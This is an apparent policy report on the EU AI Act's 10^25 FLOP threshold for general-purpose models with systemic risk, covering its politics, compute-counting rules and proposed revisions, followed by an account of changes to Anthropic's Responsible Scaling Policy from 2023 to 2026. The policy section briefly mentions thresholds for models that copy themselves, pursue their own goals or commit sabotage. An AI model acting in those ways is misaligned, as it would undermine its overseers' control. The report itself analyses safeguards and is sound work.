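Most providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission assessed as adequate. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models, so the code remains the main practical route. A provider that prefers another route has to argue to the Commission that the alternative is adequate.

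These duties were only weakly enforceable until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. From that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, commission its own evaluations and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

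Testing, security and incident reporting are largely fixed costs, so they take up a larger share of the budget at a developer with a few hundred staff than at Google. This explains much of the politics that followed.

### The 2023 compromise and the campaign for a higher number

The threshold was originally meant to limit who would bear the heavier duties. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing that developers of the largest models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The European Parliament wanted binding rules. The December 2023 deal put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those above 10^25 FLOP. An earlier draft, preserved as Algolia's *Article 52a*, has the same threshold and the same instruction to update it as the final Act, though lawyers later renumbered the article.

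The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, presented the value as provisional. It said that the Act "initially lays down" 10^25 and gave two examples of what an update might do: adjust the value, or introduce additional thresholds alongside it. It also said that a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler's estimate was $7 million.

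By the summer of 2025, France and Germany, two of the governments behind the 2023 paper, were asking for a higher threshold. They wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Germany was also arguing for lighter AI rules in general. Its digital ministry described talks with the Commission to "prevent and reduce overregulation", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, and the Swedish prime minister had called for a pause in the parts of the Act not yet in force.

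Mistral is probably the European company with the most to gain from a higher threshold. Its Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 13.6 trillion training tokens, fewer than the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1. Mistral did not publish its token count, but a model of this class is clearly close to the threshold or over it. A threshold of 10^26 would keep the same model exempt up to about 136 trillion tokens.

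Germany has no comparable developer, so its interest more likely lay in future models and in companies that adapt models built by others. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model with systemic risk generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the threshold, currently about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A higher threshold would raise this limit too, though the Commission thinks few modifications reach it today.

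Bertuzzi also reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent voice on the technology's dangers, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Since Article 52 already contains one, they presumably wanted a procedure that providers could use routinely. A crude threshold is more tolerable if providers wrongly caught by it can rebut the presumption quickly, and this matters more as the threshold ages. France and Germany also wanted a revision, but they sought relief for particular companies, while the experts wanted a rule that identified the right models.

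### An update that the Commission planned and did not make

In July 2025, the Commission planned to inform the member states at the European AI Board's meeting on 18 September. It preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider package for simplifying EU digital law, because it could revise the number on its own.

No published draft followed the meeting. The next information came from an internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had "de-prioritized" several measures, including the criteria for designating a model with systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a summary of the same document, lists a review of the compute threshold as a priority. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission meant to review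 the number and postpone work on individual designation. The list ranked a procedural act on enforcement and fines first, and it was unclear whether de-prioritized measures had been dropped for the year or only ranked lower.

Two months later, on 9 April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the review had not led the Commission to promise an update, despite requests from experts and governments, and that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months. He saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. This conflict was more pressing because enforcement would begin in August, and companies preparing for it could not tell whether the threshold would change before then.

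### What the Omnibus left alone

The member states and Parliament amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. They did not change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the presumption, the notification and rebuttal procedure, and the duties of providers. The amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56 in the official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The Commission's consolidated version marks every passage that the Omnibus altered, and none is in Article 51.

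The legislators were focused on other matters, mainly a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. In February 2026, twenty-one member states sent written comments on one draft, collected in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The general comments at the start are about a proposed ban on AI-made sexual imagery, fixed deadlines for high-risk systems and the risk of running late. The compute threshold does not come up in them. In its general comments, Germany calls its views preliminary and refers to a position paper from October 2025 and to comments it had sent in January.

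For general-purpose models, the Omnibus mostly changed who supervises what. The AI Office gained sole authority over many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also gained authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, and it is now entitled to adequate resources. Under the rewritten Article 56, the Commission still publishes its assessment of whether codes of practice are adequate, but the article no longer provides for it to give a code general validity throughout the Union. None of these changes affects which models have systemic risk. The Commission avoided reopening a difficult bargain in Parliament by keeping the threshold out of the package, but it also lost the one legislative deadline that might have forced a decision.

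### How many models are above the threshold

The best-known count comes from Epoch AI, which had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a secondhand report from the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions, puts the count in Epoch's 7 May 2026 update at more than 30 and presents this as more than a doubling. A month earlier, the site had put the number of "notable" models in Epoch's database at 12. The site's two figures probably refer to different subsets, and the larger one may be no newer than June 2025. "More than 30" is therefore best read as a minimum, and it is weak evidence of growth during 2026.

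Epoch's count also differs from the number of models with the legal status. Epoch uses public information to estimate compute for models released anywhere, including some that aren't sold in Europe. The Commission counts all versions that a provider derives from the same large training run as one model, even if they have different product names. The legal number could therefore be lower than Epoch's, or it could be higher if developers have not disclosed enough for Epoch to estimate some models' compute. Even so, the change since the Commission wrote of "a handful of companies" is large.

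### The position in December 2026

The Commission had not published a draft delegated act on the threshold by early December 2026. An act adopted that month would not have taken effect immediately, because Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model individually under Article 51 either. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports a Commission decision of 31 August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after ChatGPT reported more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. That law also refers to "systemic risks", but the designation applies to a service because of its reach and does not affect the status of the models behind it.

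The scientists who could prompt an individual designation have only recently begun work. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes them as a panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they first met in person on 23 November.

The Commission's explanation of the rebuttal procedure mentions no case in which it accepted a rebuttal. This is weak evidence that it has accepted none, since the explanation is general guidance and a provider may have little reason to advertise that its model is less capable than the best models.

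The AI Office has been more active with the companies already in scope. In late August it sent more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, requests for information about safety and security. It was reviewing the answers in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not imply that any company broke the law. Days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of enforcement. Article 55 sets the duty to report serious incidents involving a general-purpose model, so whether that duty covers a given model depends largely on the 10^25 FLOP presumption.

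### Raise it, keep it, lower it or add to it

An argument for a higher threshold can be made from the Act's own definition, which compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is now very unlikely to match them, since Grok-3 used perhaps 40 to 50 times the threshold. The presumption is therefore false for a growing share of the models it covers, and their providers carry duties meant for providers of the most advanced models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would remove most of these errors.

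The objection to raising the threshold is that a model does not become safer because others have overtaken it. If a model could help someone build a weapon in 2024, when it was among the best, it can still do so. The argument for raising the threshold is stronger as a reading of the Act than as an argument about safety, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the leading models rather than to a fixed level of danger. A government that relies on this argument should openly accept that the models it exempts may still be dangerous. The French and German case was reportedly about burdens on companies, not evidence that the exempted models are harmless.

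Keeping 10^25 offers certainty when enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office is also collecting its first compliance information on models near the threshold, which it would need to choose a better number, and exempting those models first would end the collection. But what the rule covers drifts even if the number stays the same, and the legislators made clear from the start that the value was temporary. Announcing a change early and phasing it in would give companies more certainty than leaving them to guess whether one is coming.

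The case for lowering the threshold is that some models are highly capable despite using little computation. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* argues that an efficient model below the threshold can develop more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just above it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows that this is a practical concern. It came close to the leading models of its day on many benchmarks, but its developer reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

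A threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would also include many weaker models and smaller developers. The Act has a more precise tool, individual designation, which the Commission describes as the answer to models that pose systemic risk below the threshold. Designation would resolve the issue if the Commission used it, but no designation is known, and work on the criteria was postponed in early 2026.

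Adding other measures to the compute threshold is the option closest to Recital 111. The Commission could presume high-impact capabilities from benchmark scores or a large number of users as well as from compute. It could also use compute only to identify the leading models, as Erben and colleagues proposed. Such rules would follow the definition more closely. However, a provider could not know in advance whether its model would rank among the leaders, and a rule based only on benchmark scores or user numbers would not give the early notice that compute does.

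This is why the experts' combination of a revised threshold and a working rebuttal procedure is the most defensible of the proposals. Compute would remain the initial filter, and test results would decide which models keep the status. But with more than 30 models above the current threshold, routine rebuttals could strain the AI Office's capacity by bringing it dozens of technical disputes about what the most advanced models can do. Even this approach therefore probably needs a higher threshold to keep the caseload manageable, which would leave more models that could be covered only by individual designation.

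## How can a threshold move while its number stays the same?

The EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP since 2024, but which models exceed it also depends on how providers count computation and what technology lets them do with it. The European Commission wrote the counting rules in 2025 and can revise them on its own. Advances in technology, whose pace nobody controls, have probably changed what the threshold covers more than the counting rules have.

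### What the Commission counts

The AI Act applies the threshold to the cumulative computation used for training. A recital gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples, which leaves many cases open. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, sets out rules for those cases. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it can amend them without the objection period that Parliament and the member states have for a delegated act, so the counting rule is much easier to change than the number.

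As a general rule, providers count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and always anything that directly updated its parameters.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
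| Training other models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach the new one (distillation) |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

The exclusion for parent models matters most for small, capable models. A developer can train a parent with 10^26 FLOP and use its outputs to train a much smaller model. It gains some of the parent's ability, but the parent's training compute does not count toward the smaller model's total.

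Because the Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, further training after release adds to that model's total compute. A model can therefore cross the threshold while already on the market, so providers have to keep monitoring the total.

Providers may estimate the total from the hardware, adjusting for the share of peak speed the chips achieved, or from the model's design, using the standard figure of six operations per parameter per token. They may also use any other method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider whose true total is just over 10^25 could therefore follow the guidelines in good faith, estimate 7.8 × 10^24, and not know it is over the threshold.

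### One model on both sides of the threshold

By the usual rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the threshold.

Now suppose 600 billion of those tokens are synthetic. An earlier model of the same size wrote ten candidate answers for each one the developer kept, so it generated 6 trillion tokens in all. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the generation took 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

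| Counting choice | Generation counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates count | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| Only the answers kept count | 1.2 × 10^23 | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| No generation counts | 0 | 9.0 × 10^24 |

The Commission's rule for private data is in the first row, which puts the model over the threshold. If the data were publicly accessible, the third row would apply and the model would be under the threshold, though its weights and abilities are the same in every row. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

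The choice of estimation method, which the Commission leaves to the provider, can matter even more. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and design-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. With a difference of that size, one method could give 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25 for the same model.

### How the draft became the final text

In April 2025 the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* set out a preliminary version of the guidelines, and the Commission changed several of the numbers in it within three months, before the guidelines took effect.

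One threshold determines which models count as general-purpose, and so carry even the lighter duties. The EU AI Act gives no compute figure for this, so the AI Office proposed presuming that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 and limited the image and video models it covers to those that work from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the Commission also changed the test from a presumption to an "indicative criterion". A narrow model can therefore exceed the figure and still fall outside the rules, while an unusually general model may be covered even if it is below the figure.

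The Commission relaxed the threshold by raising it tenfold, but it explained the increase in a footnote and published its arithmetic. Both versions started from a recital under which models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The AI Office had used four reference models of about that size or somewhat larger, trained with 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission dropped the smaller ones because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. Its new list has eight models, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. This suggests that developers now train small models on far more data than they used to.

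The rule for firms that modify someone else's model changed more. Under the final text, a firm becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The AI Office's draft had set the limit at a third of the fixed thresholds, or about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for those attached to systemic risk, although Orrick describes the draft as using the same ratio as the final text. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit for the systemic-risk duties therefore rose from 3 × 10^24 to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A firm could use more than 10^25 FLOP to modify that model and still not count as a provider, even though training a new model with that much compute would cross the systemic-risk threshold.

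The Commission argues that the limit should be relative because the same change takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says the rule supports innovation and that it expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

The final text also lacks a safeguard that was in the draft. Under the draft, the AI Office would have applied the systemic-risk duties to a modifier who knew, or should have known, that the compute used for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and modified with another 2.5 × 10^24 has a combined total of 1.05 × 10^25, but the modification is only 31 per cent of the original compute. Under the final criterion the modifier is not a provider, and the original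 developer is below the threshold, so the presumption does not impose the heavier duties on either of them.

### What 10^25 FLOP can buy

A threshold's coverage can drift even when nobody revises the text. One cause is that developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability, and this effect compounds quickly. The table shows how much training compute would be needed to match the ability of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, at two possible rates of improvement.

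| Year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

At the faster rate, a model with the abilities the threshold was meant to catch in 2023 would by 2026 fall below even the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models.

The lower rate is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used results from 231 language models to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95 per cent interval runs from five to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. After three years at those rates, the compute required would be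 between about 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, used benchmark scores and found higher rates.

There is also reason to doubt the low figures in the table. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly. Extrapolating a single rate down to 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP therefore probably overstates what models of that size can do. Erben and colleagues add that testing this properly at the frontier would be prohibitively expensive, so the uncertainty is unlikely to shrink soon. But even if algorithmic progress were only 1.8-fold a year, the 2023 threshold would have to fall by a factor of six by 2026 to keep covering models with the same abilities.

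### Why the same number is both too low and too high

Developers have mostly used these savings to build stronger models rather than to spend less. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, the largest runs grow 64- to 125-fold in three years, so a threshold set at half the largest run in 2023 would be less than a hundredth of the largest run in 2026. Computing also gets cheaper, so more firms can afford to cross 10^25 with models far weaker than the best.

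A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. A threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP does neither, so by 2026 it covers models far behind the leaders and misses a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP that may have abilities only the leaders had in 2023.

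Erben and colleagues suggest that if a regulator lowered the number, it might need to add a condition, such as the date of development, to keep out older and weaker models.

### Ability that training compute does not capture

The comparison so far assumes that, at any given time, more training compute means more ability. Two newer practices weaken that link.

The first is heavy post-training, the stage after the main run in which developers shape how a model answers and reasons. Fine-tuning used to add about 1 per cent to a typical model's compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, Erben and colleagues cite a post-training share of about 20 per cent, a shift they say they would not have predicted a year earlier. This computation counts towards the threshold, but it can add far more ability per operation than pre-training. In one experiment they describe, a model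 with 1.3 billion parameters raised its score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute.

The simple formula can also mislead when a model is trained to reason, because the model may generate much more material than it learns from. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move during self-play and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. A count based on training examples alone would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the search, and the Commission's general rule seems to require the same.

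Reasoning at run time is harder to cover with a training threshold. A model can improve its answer by working through intermediate steps, or by producing several answers and choosing the best. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to produce a 500-token answer, and about 10^16 to produce one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer answer may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, but the model's training compute is the same. The AI Office's draft expressly left out methods that improve a model only when it is in use. Erben and colleagues would also leave them out, because downstream firms are often the ones that apply them.

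Because of these practices, a newer and more capable model can use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that this was probably true of GPT-5, which is generally more capable than GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed the drop in compute to OpenAI getting better returns from more post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. Both models were almost certainly above 10^25, so the presumption would cover both, but a regulator that ranked them by compute would put the less capable model first. The finding is an estimate because OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

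### What the Joint Research Centre's experts propose

The Commission had outside advice on these problems. Its Joint Research Centre assembled a pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025 and released six of their studies in October 2025. The studies express their authors' views, not the Commission's. They cover subjects such as identifying high-impact capabilities, using safety benchmarks, and measuring how many people a model reaches. One describes how to use changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is a new model, whereas the one-third rule considers only compute.

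Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 would catch too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator can examine only a limited number thoroughly. Their lowest forecast for August 2025 was 25 models above 10^25, and their highest for a year later was 2,007. Such a wide range makes it hard to justify any particular number, which is a good reason to review the threshold often, and they propose doing so twice a year. With compute growing four- to fivefold annually, each review would have to allow for roughly a doubling before the next. They prefer continuous assessment by permanent expert staff to an automatic formula, partly because a leading developer could shift the formula's result by choosing when to disclose a very large run.

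They would have providers report both a hardware-based and a design-based estimate of compute and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product). For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, that gives about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. They would not count reusable synthetic data, even though the recital mentions it, because a developer can use the same data to train many models. They would also let providers leave minor techniques out of detailed tracking if these together used less than 20 per cent of the total, so a model with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 could drop below the current threshold. They argue that errors of this size hardly matter because compute thresholds distinguish orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for choosing which models to examine, but less so when a legal duty begins at an exact number.

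Erben and colleagues would have the Commission individually designate capable models that were trained with little compute, and lower the threshold only as a last resort. The Commission is not known to have used its power to designate models individually.

### Who can check the count

Few people outside a company can establish whether its model is above a compute threshold. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Others treat parameter counts and training data as trade secrets. Providers above the threshold must give the Commission their compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it, but the Commission keeps business secrets confidential.

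Even the much lower 10^23 criterion is hard to apply from outside. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. More than a third of the candidates were therefore uncertain.

The AI Office is better placed, because it can demand documents and compare a provider's two estimates with each other, with energy use and with the model's performance. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A provider that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would pass that test. Estimating compute from benchmark scores has also become less reliable, since post-training can raise scores with little extra compute. Cloud companies' records would be stronger evidence,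 but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the Act lets the AI Office demand those records.

Outside estimates are still accurate enough to show that the largest models exceed the EU threshold. Even if Epoch's figure for Grok-3 were wrong by a factor of two, the model would be at least 20 times over. For Mistral Large 2, an error of that size could change whether the model is over the threshold.

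## How did Anthropic's thresholds change between 2023 and 2026?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first four, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a dangerous model until its safeguards were ready. In version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, it dropped that commitment and turned the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish much more about the risks of its models.

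Anthropic can revise its policy without outside approval. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Anthropic must publish each version by the day it takes effect and list the changes in a log.

| Version | Relaxed | Tightened | Clarified or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
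| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers higher safeguards; routine testing every six months instead of three; fixed safety buffer dropped; wider exception for what rivals do | Threshold for AI research added; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Fixed tests replaced by a duty to argue that a model is far from the threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level in advance dropped | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes added | AI research threshold split in two |
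| 2.2, May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; stronger future safeguards become recommendations; lower AI research threshold removed | Risk Reports, Frontier Safety Roadmap, sabotage threshold | |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | | AI research threshold redefined; freedom to pause stated |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | Trust may request outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
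| 3.3, May 2026 | | | Novel-weapons threshold needs more ability but less damage |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold harder to reach than in 3.1; fewer staff see full Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | |

### Version 1.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and other models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous ability but were too unreliable to add much risk. Each level had one set of measures for storing a model and another for deploying it.

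A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe (something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) compared with what search engines and textbooks already allowed. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Either ability counted if someone could bring it out with further work costing less than 1 per cent of the training budget, because a thief could cheaply strip out a model's safety training.

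Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights and states could steal them only at significant expense. Anthropic could deploy the model only if world-class experts had tried to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed.

Anthropic's testing schedule included a safety margin. Anthropic would test every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation. It aimed for the tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which real danger would begin. A model that just missed the trigger at one test would then be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level after a fourfold increase, when it would be tested again. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate.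 It could resume if it found the test too cautious and wrote a better one. Otherwise it would wait until it had defined the next level and put the storage measures in place.

Anthropic wrote that following the levels "implies that we commit to pause" scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to make them safe. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described its policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and said the pause commitment was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

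In 2023, Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 because it thought that any attempt to specify distant levels would soon be out of date. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, the tests for ASL-5 before its first ASL-4 model, and so on. This was meant to ensure that guardrails always existed for the next model.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by restating the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but it changed much of how that promise would be carried out. "ASL" now referred to a set of safeguards instead of a kind of model, and separate "Capability Thresholds" determined when each set was required.

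In 2023, passing the autonomy test would have triggered ASL-3, but from October 2024 a comparable result counted as a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more, and that it no longer thought those abilities called for ASL-3 protection. The change may well be a correction as well as a relaxation, but the changelog cites no test results to support it. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, an ability that version 1.0 had mentioned only among its early guesses about ASL-4.

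Anthropic also replaced its prespecified tests with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot make that case. This is stricter than waiting for a positive test result, but it leaves more room for judgment than a fixed pass mark did, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case is good enough. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer too, because it had concluded that nobody could yet confidently predict the right margin.

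Alongside the new version, Anthropic reported four lapses of its own. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and had replaced the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the old text required it to do. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in steps. The tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk.

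The lapses were small, and few companies voluntarily disclose such things. Anthropic responded to all but one by changing the policy: it doubled the interval between assessments to six months, settled the ambiguity about updating the tasks, and stopped requiring the buffer. For the remaining lapse, the missing techniques, it began tracking the gaps. Anthropic doubled the interval because quarterly deadlines had pushed its teams into frequent, hurried testing at the expense of improving the tests, which is a better reason than a three-day delay. It kept the fourfold trigger, so a large jump in ability would still prompt a full assessment before six months were up.

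Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The existing threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background make such weapons. The new one, CBRN-4, covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, for example by bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons team.

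The AI research threshold became two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up progress, which Anthropic defined as two years' worth of advance at the 2018–2024 average in a single year. The company estimated that average by multiplying three yearly rates:

4.2 (more computation) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (better post-training) ≈ 35.

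Two years of progress at that rate, compressed into one, would be a gain of 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The figure for algorithms matches the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but the figure for post-training was an informal guess.

Anthropic presented the split as a clarification, but it probably relaxed the requirements for the lower threshold. When the company announced version 2.0, it had said the combined threshold would require elevated security, potentially ASL-4 or higher. After the split, AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Only AI R&D-5 still required ASL-4 security or higher.

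In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. It argued that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is sound, since a model may be near a dangerous ability in biology and far from one in software, but under the 2023 promise, Anthropic also had to decide what crossing a threshold should mean before reaching it. Version 2.2 kept a weaker form of that protection, under which Anthropic would describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold.

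Version 2.2 changed one footnote, in the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new wording extended this exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still required protection against employees without such access. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe would most likely need many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared method of defeating its filters was more likely to lead to that than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, but the excluded insiders are the best placed to do so, so the revision weakened the security required once a model crosses the threshold.

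### What version 3.0 changed

The central change in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a table of safeguards. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other lists what it believes every leading developer would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, a standard Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone.

| Ability or use of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
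|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helps expert-backed teams make novel ones | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to the likeliest routes; advise policymakers | A similar argument that holds against well-resourced attackers |
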